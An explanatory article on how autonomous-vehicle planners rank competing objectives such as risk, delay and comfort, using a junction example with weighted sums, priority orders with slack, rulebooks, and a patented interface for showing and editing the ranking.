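# Interfaces for explaining and adjusting trade-offs between objectives in autonomous vehicles

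## Competing objectives in driving and the people who judge them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Its perception software detects lanes, signs and other road users, its planning software chooses the next manoeuvre and a path for it, and its control software turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. The planner has to serve several conflicting aims at once. For example, a quicker crossing may leave a cyclist less room. Interfaces for explaining and adjusting trade-offs are the screens, voice systems, menus and operator consoles that let a person learn how the vehicle resolved such a conflict and, in some designs, change how it resolves the next one. Work on them draws on robot planning, research into how people use machines, and explainable AI, which tries to make the output of AI software understandable to people.

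### One junction, three options

A car with one passenger approaches a junction without traffic lights. A cyclist ahead, close to the crossing point, may or may not ride across. The car can stop, edge forward or go. Stopping carries the least risk to the cyclist, going takes the least time, and edging forward gives the smoothest ride because the car doesn't have to stop and start again.

Risk, travel time and comfort are objectives, meaning quantities the vehicle tries to improve. A trade-off exists when the car can improve one objective only by making another worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping adds eight seconds to the trip, edging forward adds four and going adds none, while the chance of a conflict with the cyclist rises in the same order. These figures don't determine which option is best until someone ranks the objectives, either with weights or with a priority order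 that allows some slack.

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option improves one objective without worsening another. All three options at the junction are Pareto-optimal. If an ordinary stop is just as safe, slamming on the brakes and then waiting the same eight seconds is not, because the passenger gets a rougher ride and nobody benefits. Software can discard such options without asking anyone. The choice among the Pareto-optimal options depends on what people care about, so explanations and controls are useful there.

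Driving is also a sequence of choices. If the car edges forward, the cyclist may stop or ride on, and a moment later the car has to choose again. Engineers model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states (where the car and the cyclist are, how long each has waited), actions (stop, edge, go), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action) and a reward or cost for each objective. A policy is the rule that gives the car's action in every state. A good policy does well over the whole crossing, so it may choose an action that is worse for the next second if it leads to a better result over the next ten seconds.

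The car can rarely observe the full state. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) gives two reasons that apply to driving: buildings and vehicles hide other road users, and the intentions of drivers and pedestrians are uncertain. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) therefore uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and its policy maps beliefs to actions.

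Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017), in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, gave a prototype car three actions, which were stop, edge and go. Their software sets up a small POMDP for every road user it detects near the junction, each POMDP recommends an action, and the car takes the most cautious recommendation. In a simulated bike crossing, their car took 16.4 units of time (the paper gives no unit, though seconds seem likely), compared with 13.8 for a car that ignored all other road users and 19.8 for one that waited until they were all more than 15 metres away. Over six scenarios, the car that ignored others encountered every potential incident, while the car using the planner avoided them all.

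The loss from extra caution varied a great deal in those tests. Compared with the planner, the car that always waited lost 1.9 units in a scenario with two other vehicles and 20.3 in one with a vehicle and a pedestrian. A passenger who asks for "more caution" can't know how large the loss will be.

The planner's score also makes it hard to tell people how much risk a stop avoided. In the model of Wray and colleagues, every time step adds a penalty of one unit until the car reaches its goal, and a state in which the car and another vehicle block each other inside the junction is a dead end that the car never leaves. The score combines risk and delay in a single number, so an engineer would have to work the probability of the dead end back out of the model to show the risk avoided. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) also balanced its objectives by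 tuning the reward function, so whoever does the tuning sets the trade-off. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) compared four planners on the choice to stop, yield or proceed at simulated four-way junctions.

### Who wants an explanation, and how long they have

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a literature survey, sorts the people who may need an explanation into end users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. End users include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and an "auxiliary driver" who can take part in the driving. The survey has no category for a remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who responds to its queries or instructs it over a network. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds a class of technically skilled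 end users, such as pilots, who need more detailed information than the public does. Remote operators fit better in this class.

Four roles matter most for adjusting a trade-off. The surveyed role lists don't include response times, so the times below are rough estimates for the junction scene.

| Person | What they can see | Time to judge | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The road through the window and whatever the cabin display shows | Seconds at the junction, as long as they like after the ride | A preference for later junctions, such as a calmer driving profile (a named preset) |
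| Supervising driver | The road, the mirrors and the instruments | A second or two before the car acts | The present action, by an override such as braking or steering |
| Remote operator | Camera images and a map, with some network delay | As long as the car can safely stand still | The answer to the vehicle's question, or approval of a manoeuvre |
| Engineer or fleet manager | Logs of many crossings, the model and its rewards | Hours to weeks | The objectives, their ranking and their limits, for every car on that software |

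The supervising driver has the most control over what the car is doing now and the least time to read anything. Level 3 of the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE International makes this harder still. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes a Level 3 driver as someone who may do other things while the car drives but must be ready to take over at any moment. A sentence comparing seconds saved with risk added doesn't help a driver who has just looked up from a phone, though it might suit the passenger ten minutes later.

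A driver's override gives engineers little information about why the driver intervened. A driver who brakes at a junction may think the car gives too little weight to a cyclist's safety, or may have seen a pothole. An engineer can ask the driver for the reason and change how the car ranks its objectives, but was not in the car to see what happened.

### What, why and why not

When a car stops, a passenger may ask what it is doing, and the answer is that it is stopping. Omeiza and colleagues class "what" questions as non-causal because the answer contains no reason. Such an answer can still be the most useful one for a supervising driver, who mainly needs to know whether to intervene.

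If a passenger asks why the car stopped, a typical answer is that a cyclist is ahead. This gives a cause but does not explain why the car stopped instead of edging forward, because the cyclist would have been just as good a reason to edge forward. A fuller answer, that stopping was safest, names an objective but omits what the passenger gave up for it.

The passenger sees the trade-off only after asking why the car did not edge forward. Edging forward would have saved about four seconds but raised the chance of a conflict with the cyclist. Knowing both effects, the passenger can say that the car got the balance wrong. Researchers call an answer like this a contrastive explanation, meaning one that says why the vehicle chose an option over a named alternative. It exposes a trade-off only if the alternative is itself Pareto-optimal. If the passenger asks why the car did not slam on the brakes,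 the answer is that doing so would have reduced comfort without improving anything else.

Omeiza and colleagues also list "what if" questions. Most of these change the circumstances (what if the cyclist had been standing still?) and so test how the policy responds to the scene. A question that changes the objectives, such as what the car would do if the passenger were in a hurry, is close to a request for a different setting.

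Much of the explanation technology that researchers propose addresses only "why" questions. A common method draws a heat map over the camera image to mark the regions that most influenced a neural network's output. If the map highlights the cyclist, the passenger learns only that the cyclist mattered, and even that may be wrong. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible, meaning intuitively right, without being faithful to what the network computed. They also distinguish a traceable system, where an auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output, from a justifiable decision, where one can explain why the output was good without explaining the computation. An engineer debugging the car's behavior at the junction needs traceability, while a passenger asking a why-not question needs a justification, which has to be based on some agreed ranking of objectives.

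Some evidence suggests that contrastive explanations help. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) describes a study by Omeiza and co-workers in which why-not explanations improved participants' understanding the most. The same review cites a study by Shen and co-workers, who found that people agree on the need for an explanation in near-crash and emergency scenes, but agree much less in ordinary driving. Trade-offs between travel time and comfort arise mostly in ordinary driving, where fewer people want to hear about them, and a near-crash leaves no time for a comparison. Letting passengers request an explanation, or see it after the ride, avoids both problems.

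### From an explanation to a different policy

An explanation that shows a trade-off can prompt the passenger to correct it, so explanation and correction form a loop. Designers rank the objectives, and the resulting policy picks an action, in this case stopping. The interface explains the choice by comparing it with an alternative. The passenger replies that four seconds was too long to wait when the cyclist was so far away. The software then revises the ranking and computes a new policy. At the next similar junction the car edges forward, which may require a new explanation.

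Each step can fail separately. The explanation may not match the computation behind the action. The correction may be ambiguous, because the passenger has not said whether it covers distant cyclists, all cyclists, or only this morning. And a revised policy can change the car's behaviour at junctions the passenger never considered.

Kong and colleagues define an explainable interface as two-way communication that adapts to the working states of both the person and the machine. In their architecture, the explaining and controlling parts may share one interface or be separate, with explanations on demand as a compromise. Many systems called explainable AI would not meet this definition because they give the person no way to reply.

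Two studies that Omeiza and colleagues summarise suggest that people would use such a channel. Mok and co-workers used hidden human operators to simulate the automation in a driving simulator, and participants wanted to share control with the vehicle rather than take it over completely. Park and co-workers presented 18 driving scenarios and found significant differences in how people interpreted them and in what they wanted the vehicle to do. People's impressions of the vehicle improved more when its decision matched their own preference. These differences suggest that even a well-chosen fixed policy would not suit everyone at the junction.

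### What the literature surveys cover

The surveys differ on which part of the driving software has received most attention. Omeiza and colleagues tabulate 20 papers that they present as representative of the field. Seventeen concern perception, including one that also covers vehicle control, and three concern planning. Two of the planning papers explain the plans of robots in general, and the third explains a model of collision risk. Two of the 20 papers offer contrastive explanations, both by Omeiza and co-workers.

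Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three publication databases in September 2023 and arrived at 84 publications. Their tables list about 36 methods for planning and prediction, 22 for perception, 20 for end-to-end systems (in which one neural network replaces the separate parts) and 2 for control. By this count, control is neglected and planning looks well served. Their count represents the whole field more reliably than the 2021 survey because their search is repeatable. They describe the 2021 survey as neither reproducible nor complete, especially for perception and planning.

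The figure for planning, however, overstates how much of this work explains the car's own choices. By the task labels in those tables, about 21 of the 36 methods predict what road users will do, score a risk or detect an anomaly, while around 15 concern a choice the car makes. The classification records how a method represents information, when it produces an explanation, and in what form, scope and medium, but it has no category for a conflict between objectives. User studies are also rare, with about seven among the roughly 80 tabulated methods, and Kuznietsov and colleagues see a disconnect between research on what end users need and research on explaining the driving software.

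The search method may partly explain why the surveys contain so little about trade-offs. A paper had to mention explanation or interpretation together with safety or trust, and work on driver preferences or on planning with several objectives often uses neither set of terms. The surveys are therefore good evidence that explanation research has rarely addressed trade-offs, but weaker evidence that nobody has built the components of an interface for explaining or adjusting them.

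The planning explanations that Omeiza and colleagues describe come mostly from outside driving. XAI-PLAN lets a user try an alternative action in a plan, compares the resulting plan with the planner's own, and explains the difference. Why-Plan compares a person's objectives in path planning with the robot's. For cars, Omeiza and colleagues recommend that authorised bodies be able to obtain the plans a vehicle considered and the risk value of each. This information would only partly explain why the vehicle rejected an option, because it would cover risk but not travel time or comfort. It would also go to investigators rather than passengers.

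## How a planner ranks objectives: weights, priority orders and slack

Stopping, edging forward and going at the junction are all Pareto-optimal, so the planner needs a way to rank them. The form of the ranking also limits the interface, which can faithfully explain a choice only in the terms the planner computes with and can let people change only what the planner keeps as a setting. Most planners use a weighted sum, a priority order (with or without slack) or a partial order, which leaves some pairs of objectives unranked.

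An example with invented numbers shows how weights, priority orders and slack behave. Risk is the probability of a conflict with the cyclist, and delay is the number of seconds lost at the crossing. Stopping has risk 0 and delay 12, edging forward has risk 0.08 and delay 7, and going has risk 0.4 and delay 4. Real risks would be far smaller, but large ones make the arithmetic easier to read. For now, the car chooses once for the whole crossing.

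### The weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight w on risk, the score of an option is

score = −w × risk − delay

and the car takes the option with the highest score. At w = 30, stopping scores −12, edging −9.4 and going −16, so the car edges forward. Edging beats stopping as long as 0.08w + 7 is less than 12, which means w below 62.5. It beats going as long as 0.08w + 7 is less than 0.4w + 4, which means w above 9.375. Between those two values the car edges, below them it goes, and above them it stops.

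Weighting combines several objectives into one, so engineers can still use every standard method for solving an ordinary MDP. Because w is a single number, an interface can present it as a slider. Some trained policies accept such numbers while the car is driving. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, a vector of four preferences scales the policy's value estimates. The car can also break its score down for a passenger, for example by reporting that edging lost 2.4 points for risk and 7 for delay.

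Those points are hard to interpret because a weight doesn't show the units being exchanged. In this example, w is a number of seconds per conflict. A passenger who leaves the slider at 30 has agreed, probably without knowing it, that a conflict with a cyclist that is sure to happen is no worse than a 30-second delay. The interface could show the exchange rate, for instance that the car accepts one percentage point of risk to save 0.3 seconds. That works for risk and time, but less well for comfort. Planners often compute comfort from several measures of acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and people have no intuition for a unit of that mixture.

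Engineers also find it difficult to choose the weights. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) warns that weights that balance the objectives correctly are hard to specify, and that bad ones can cause unexpected behaviour. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) adds that good weights depend heavily on context, and that misaligned ones have produced policies that favour comfort or efficiency at the expense of safety.

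### An option that no weight selects

Suppose the cyclist rides slowly and edging forward takes 11 seconds instead of 7. Edging is still Pareto-optimal, since it is safer than going and quicker than stopping. But it beats stopping only if w is below 12.5 and beats going only if w is above 21.875, so no value of w makes it the best choice. The table compares a few weights with a few values of slack, the extra risk the car may accept to save time.

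| Setting | Choice if edging takes 7 seconds | Choice if edging takes 11 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| w = 5 | Go | Go |
| w = 15 | Edge | Go |
| w = 30 | Edge | Stop |
| w = 100 | Stop | Stop |
| Slack 0 | Stop | Stop |
| Slack 0.1 | Edge | Edge |
| Slack 0.5 | Go | Go |

A plot of delay against risk explains the gap. On a straight line from stop to go, a risk of 0.08 corresponds to a delay of 10.4 seconds, so edging lies below the line when it takes 7 seconds and above it when it takes 11. A car that chose at random, going one time in five and stopping otherwise, would average the same risk of 0.08 and a delay of 10.4 seconds, so it would beat an 11-second edge on average. A weighted sum scores this mixture between stopping and going, so one of the two scores at least as well as the mixture. For every positive weight, either stopping or going therefore scores better than the 11-second edge.

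A passenger who moves the slider from one end to the other would see the car switch directly from going to stopping at w = 20. They might reasonably conclude that the car can't edge forward.

Whether this is a defect depends on how one thinks about risk. A defender of weights can argue that choosing to edge forward, the 11-second option, looks inconsistent. Compared with stopping, edging adds 8 percentage points of risk to save one second. Going instead of edging adds 32 points to save seven seconds, which is under 5 points per second, so anyone who accepts the first trade should accept the second. But many people will accept a little risk to avoid the longest wait and refuse any risk above a certain level, however much time it would save. That preference is coherent, but a weighted sum can't express it.

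Other kinds of score can select edging. For example, the car can score each option by the larger of its delay and w × risk, then pick the option with the lowest score. At w = 100, stopping scores 12, edging 11 and going 40. Edging wins for any w between 27.5 and 150. Scores like this are harder to plan with over many steps, because a trip's score is no longer the sum of the scores of its parts. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an approximation algorithm for smooth nonlinear scores and reports that the algorithm's policies can differ substantially in quality from those of simpler baselines. A nonlinear score is also no easier to explain to a passenger than a weight.

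### A priority order with slack

A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, ranks options by risk first and uses delay only to choose between equally safe ones, so the car always stops at the junction. Any weight w above 62.5 has the same effect here, but the weight needed grows as the gap in risk shrinks. If edging carried a risk of 0.0001 and still took 7 seconds, w would have to exceed 50,000 to keep the car stationary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), which is not the similarly titled paper by Abouelazm and colleagues, identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent a person's preferences in an MDP, so the model needs a reward with two ranked parts.

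The obvious objection to a strict order is that it ignores large gains lower down. It would hold a car at the junction for ten minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, made this objection to earlier work and answered it by adding slack. Their planner handles the objectives in order, and each objective passes on only the actions that are good enough:

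A<sub>i+1</sub>(s) = { a in A<sub>i</sub>(s) : V<sub>i</sub>(s) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) ≤ η<sub>i</sub> }

A<sub>i</sub>(s) is the set of actions still available in state s when the planner reaches objective i. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the expected total reward for objective i if the car takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. V<sub>i</sub>(s) is the highest Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) among the available actions, and η<sub>i</sub> is the slack for one decision. Anything the planner should minimize, such as risk or delay, counts as a negative reward, so higher values are better.

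At the junction, stopping has the best value for risk, 0. Edging is worse by 0.08 and going by 0.4. With a slack of 0, only stopping passes, so the car stops regardless of the delay. With a slack of 0.1, stopping and edging pass, and the car edges because that is quicker. With a slack of 0.5, all three pass and the car goes. The procedure doesn't depend on where edging lies relative to the straight line between stop and go, so edging wins at a slack of 0.1 whether it takes 7 seconds or 11. *Objective-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2021), a Nissan patent application, uses the same filter for stop, edge and go, with the slack called a buffer value.

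The filter allows a more useful explanation than a score does. The car can report that going exceeded the risk allowance and that edging was the quicker of the two options left. A passenger can follow both steps and object to either the allowance or the order. The slack is also in the same units as the objective it loosens, so a person sets it as a probability of conflict or a number of seconds.

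A planner that uses slack ignores differences in risk within the allowance and rejects any option beyond it, however large the gain. With a slack of 0.1, the car would accept 0.08 of extra risk to save a tenth of a second, but would reject an option with a risk of 0.11 even if it saved an hour. When there are few options, changing the slack may also have no effect. Any slack from 0.08 up to just under 0.4 leads to edging, so a passenger who doubles it from 0.1 to 0.2 will notice no change.

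With three objectives, loosening the first can unexpectedly worsen the third. Suppose the order is risk, comfort, delay. More slack on risk may allow a very smooth but slow manoeuvre. When the planner then optimises comfort, it keeps this manoeuvre and rules out the quicker, rougher ones, so the trip takes longer even though the passenger has just told the car to be less cautious. Miura and colleagues saw fluctuations of this sort in their experiments and explained that a better result on the second objective tightens the limit that applies while the planner optimises the third.

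### The order can depend on the driver

Wray and colleagues also let the priority order change with the state. Their test covered route choice, not junction manoeuvres, for a semi-autonomous car that could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. They used OpenStreetMap road maps of parts of ten US cities. A state recorded the previous and current intersection, whether the driver was tired and whether the automation was on. At each intersection the planner chose the next road and, where possible, whether to switch the automation on. An attentive driver became tired with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

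The planner had two objectives to minimize, time and fatigue. Time was the seconds spent on the road plus 5 seconds per road segment for traffic lights and turns. Fatigue was proportional to driving time but counted only while a tired driver was driving manually. For an attentive driver, time came first, with a slack of 10 seconds that the planner could use to favor roads suited to automation. For a tired driver, fatigue came first. In the paper's example near Boston Common, the policy sent an attentive driver along a more direct route and a tired driver along a longer one that the car could drive itself.

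This shows that the method produces the behaviour its designers wanted, but no drivers took part, so it doesn't show whether they agree with the order or the 10 seconds.

A single set of weights may be unable to reproduce such a policy. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state model in which the first objective ranks highest in two states and the second ranks highest in the other two. The policy that respects both orders needs one weight in some states and a conflicting weight in others. This failure differs from the one at the junction, where the car makes only one decision. Separate weights for tired and attentive drivers might avoid the conflict, but they would still not select the 11-second edge.

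Changing the priority order or the slack means solving the model again, so computing time affects what an interface can offer. On a laptop processor, the priority order took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long to solve as a weighted sum. For the largest map, from New York with 3,608 states, it took about four and a half hours, although a graphics processor reduced this to under nine minutes. These times are from 2015 machines, and a junction model can be much smaller, but the car still needs either a fast solver or a stock of policies solved in advance.

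### Slack over many decisions

A car makes many decisions on a trip, and small concessions can accumulate. If every decision may give up a little time, the total may be far more than the driver had in mind. Wray and colleagues therefore distinguish the slack for one decision, η<sub>i</sub>, from the overall slack, δ<sub>i</sub>, and link them by

η<sub>i</sub> = (1 − γ) δ<sub>i</sub>

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the model shrinks the value of each later step. The reasoning is a worst case. If the car gives up η<sub>i</sub> at every step for ever, its discounted loss is η<sub>i</sub> + γη<sub>i</sub> + γ²η<sub>i</sub> and so on, which adds up to η<sub>i</sub> / (1 − γ). Setting η<sub>i</sub> as above makes that total equal to δ<sub>i</sub>, so the loss from any state never exceeds the overall slack.

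The guarantee leaves the planner very little slack for each decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 (an invented value), an overall slack of 10 seconds allows only 0.1 seconds per decision. If the only useful detour on the trip adds 4 seconds at one intersection, the planner rejects it, even though the driver has agreed to lose 10. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein re-examined the method later in 2015 and showed, as Miura and colleagues report, that filtering actions step by step can give a result arbitrarily worse than the best policy that respects the overall slack. Wray and colleagues had already noted that engineers could relax the per-decision limit in practice, but doing so gives up the guarantee.

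The alternative is to apply the slack once, from the start of the trip. The planner finds the best achievable expected total for the first objective, adds the slack to get a limit, and then optimises the second objective over all policies that stay within that limit. It repeats this down the list, solving a constrained problem at each stage. Miura and colleagues sped this up with a search that ignores most irrelevant states. On a search-and-rescue task, gradually increasing the slack gave a finer balance between rescue time and fuel, while the step-by-step filter produced sudden jumps. The difference was smaller elsewhere. On one of three simulated racetracks, the step-by-step filter failed to trade away any time, but the resulting costs were not very different.

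The better method's best policy may be random, which makes the car's behavior harder to explain. In the junction example with an 11-second edge and a slack of 0.1, the best policy is to go one time in four, chosen at random, and stop otherwise. The average risk is then exactly 0.1 and the average delay is 10 seconds, one second less than edging. But a passenger faces a risk of 0.4 whenever the car goes, and the only honest explanation is that the choice was random. Miura and colleagues accept that policies without randomness can be useful when people need to interpret them. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, a result they credit to Pineda and co-workers, so no known method stays fast as problems grow.

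Neither version specifies what period the slack covers. A passenger who allows a risk of 0.1 may mean that as the limit for the whole journey, while the planner applies it to each crossing. If the car edged through ten crossings at a risk of 0.08 each, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 57 percent, assuming the crossings are independent. An interface that offers slack as a setting therefore has to state the period as well as the amount.

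### Partial orders and rulebooks

A priority order ranks every objective, but often nobody has a reason to rank some of them, or different people should rank different parts. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a more general model that arranges objectives in a graph with no loops. Each arrow runs from a parent objective to a child and has its own slack, the amount of the parent's value that the car may give up to improve the child. A single chain of arrows gives the priority order described above, and a fan gives a constrained MDP, which optimises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others.

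Rulebooks are the best-known partial order in driving. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone on the road, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might return the time the car spent above 45 km/h, and a harm rule might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Rules measure the degree of violation because the car sometimes has to break one, and should then break it as little as possible.

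A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking in which one rule may be above another, level with it or not comparable to it. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if every rule on which x does worse is outranked by one on which x does better. At the junction, a rulebook with risk above delay ranks stopping first, as a strict order does. A rulebook that leaves risk and delay unranked doesn't determine which of the three options is best, but it still rules out slamming on the brakes, which is not Pareto-optimal.

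*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treat the older methods as special cases of a rulebook, in which a total ranking gives the strict priority order and equal rank for all rules gives the weighted sum. But equal rank alone only rules out options that are not Pareto-optimal. To get a weighted sum, someone must also choose coefficients to merge the equal rules into one. A rulebook therefore confines the problem of setting weights to rules of the same rank.

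Censi and colleagues used a planner for a Renault Zoe research car to test how rankings change behaviour. In one scene, a stationary vehicle partly blocked the lane. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer. A passenger could understand that choice and might have a preference.

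The other scene was much less suitable for a cabin menu. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the test limited braking so that a collision was unavoidable. When one rule treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving left more distance to brake. When the rulebook split that rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions for which the car was at fault above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against traffic.

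With a rulebook, people can edit the ranking without undoing what others have decided. Censi and colleagues define three permitted changes: ranking two rules that were not comparable, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that each change keeps every strict preference the rulebook already had. If an authority has fixed the safety rules, a manufacturer can still rank some of the others. A passenger can then add a comfort preference at the bottom, which decides only among outcomes that the existing rules do not separate. The company's production code had about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. That is too many rules to read through in a vehicle, so an interface would have to work with the groups.

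Rulebooks as Censi and colleagues define them have no slack, but a threshold inside a rule can do a similar job. Their clearance rule is violated only when the car comes closer than a set distance. A risk rule could likewise return zero for any risk up to 0.1. Stopping and edging would then both comply, and the planner would choose edging because it causes less delay. Slack and thresholds behave differently when conditions get worse. Suppose fog adds 0.2 to the risk of all three options, partly because a driver behind may not see the car. Slack is measured from the best available option, so a slack of 0.1 still allows edging, at a risk of 0.28. The threshold is absolute, so all three options now violate the rule, and the car stops because stopping violates it least. A constrained MDP with a ceiling of 0.1 has no solution. A passenger who asked for "at most 10 percent risk" probably meant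 a threshold rather than slack.

### Orders and rulebooks in recent planners

Researchers have kept working on orders in 2025 and 2026, and much of the effort goes into making them fast or tolerant enough to drive with. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a research planner at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, which are safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and it plans a new three-second path ten times a second. Solving each tier in turn would preserve a true priority order, but would require several optimisations per cycle. The planner therefore uses a weighted sum, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. ("Slack" in their title means the amount by which a path violates a tier's rules,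 not an allowance that someone sets.)

The paper acknowledges that this favours the priority order without enforcing it. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small safety violation, and squaring the penalties makes this more likely. If the safety weight were 10,000 times the comfort weight (an invented ratio), a safety violation of 0.01 would incur the same penalty as a comfort violation of 1, because squaring 0.01 gives 0.0001. In effect, the car has some tolerance for small safety violations, and nobody chose the size of that tolerance. This planner treats even collision avoidance as a penalty, and only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute.

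In return, the design gives engineers a log of which rules the car relaxed in each cycle and by how much. The median solving time was 28 milliseconds and the longest was 104. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of that of a replay of the human driver's path. But compliance fell by 2.9 points on keeping off non-traversable surfaces and by 2.3 points on speed limits, mainly in the hardest scenes. A passenger might also dispute some of the tier assignments, such as the placement of following distance to other vehicles in the lowest tier, with efficiency.

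Abouelazm and colleagues use a partial order of objectives in reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error. They found that strict priorities work badly with learned values, which are noisy. The planner may give up all progress and keep the car still for what seems a negligible gain in clearance. Their method, which resembles slack, uses a network to estimate a distribution of outcomes for each action and objective. It treats two actions as equal on an objective if their distributions score within a tolerance of each other, then uses lower-ranked objectives to choose between them. In the driving simulator CARLA, the method had fewer collisions and completed more routes than versions of the same learner without the ranking.

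That tolerance is a less suitable control for passengers than the slack from 2015, because the method first rescales the estimates for each objective to a common spread. A tolerance of 0.1 is then no longer a probability or a number of seconds. Rescaling makes learning more stable, but it brings back the problem of hidden units that priority orders were supposed to avoid.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, comes closer to a ranking that a person could edit. It collects rules into groups and lets users reorder the groups instead of the individual rules. It can also adjust a default ranking to better match people's comparisons of trajectories, by swapping one pair of groups at a time. Its users are people who write test specifications, however, and a ranking that fits the annotators' average may not fit a particular passenger. Still, the method suggests that people could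 correct a ranking without seeing it, by saying which of two drives they preferred.

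## An interface that shows and edits the order of objectives

A car could display its ranking of objectives and let someone edit it, instead of working out the ranking from people's choices between drives. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2022) describe such an interface in their patent *Multiple objective explanation and control interface design*. They filed the application in December 2019 for Nissan North America, Renault and the University of Massachusetts, and it was granted in April 2022 as US 11300957 B2.

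The patent's abstract describes a loop in which the car's software receives a "multi-objective policy", which contains at least two objectives and the priority of one over the other. The interface displays the objectives and their priority, and the user changes one or more of them. The software then generates an updated policy that includes the change and uses it to choose what the car does next. The abstract doesn't specify the display's layout or the type of control, so a menu, a touchscreen diagram or a voice command would all fit.

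Wray and colleagues gave more detail about the ranking in a Nissan patent application on objective-based reasoning (US 2021/0157314), filed one month before the interface patent and published in 2021. The system it describes lets the user set the slack.

These documents describe designs but give no evidence that the designs help anyone. A patent examiner checks that an invention is new, that it isn't obvious and that a specialist could build it from the description. The applicant doesn't have to show that passengers understand the display or get a ranking they are happier with. The interface appears to have no published user test and no announced deployment.

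### What an edit would do

The earlier junction example shows how different edits would change the car's behaviour. Stopping has a risk of 0 and a delay of 12 seconds, edging forward has a risk of 0.08 and a delay of 7 seconds, and going has a risk of 0.4 and a delay of 4 seconds. The car starts with risk ranked first, with a slack of 0.1, and delay second.

| Edit | Actions that pass the first objective | What the car does |
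|---|---|---|
| None | Stop, edge | Edge |
| Reduce the slack to 0 | Stop | Stop |
| Rank delay first, with a slack of 5 seconds | Edge, go | Edge |
| Rank delay first and leave the slack at 0.1 | Go | Go |
| Redefine risk so that edging counts as 0.2 | Stop | Stop |

Reversing the order of the objectives is more hazardous than it looks, because slack is measured in the units of the objective that is allowed to worsen. When risk is first, a slack of 0.1 means a 10 percent chance of a conflict. When delay is first, the same 0.1 means a tenth of a second. Going is the only action within a tenth of a second of the shortest delay, so if a user drags delay to the top of the list and changes nothing else, the car goes, at a risk of 0.4. An interface that lets people reorder objectives should therefore ask for a new slack each time.

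The 2021 application gives its own example of changing the slack. A pedestrian approaches an intersection where the autonomous car and another vehicle are waiting at their stop lines. The car ranks risk first and the expected time to reach the other side second. With a slack of 0.1, stopping and edging forward both pass, and the car edges forward. With a slack of 0, only stopping passes. Wray and colleagues don't give the underlying risks, but the result follows from the slack rule if edging forward has a risk above 0 and no higher than 0.1, going has a risk above 0.1, and edging forward gets the car across sooner than stopping.

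Editing an objective, rather than its rank, means changing what counts towards it. The application includes four types of objective: safety, a behaviour preference such as passenger comfort, social acceptability, and time. Social acceptability covers courtesies that differ by country, region or town. For the first three, the software can score each combination of situation and action −1 if it is risky, undesirable or socially unacceptable, and 0 otherwise. A user who dislikes the car edging towards cyclists could, in principle, have that combination scored −1 under the behaviour preference without changing the safety objective.

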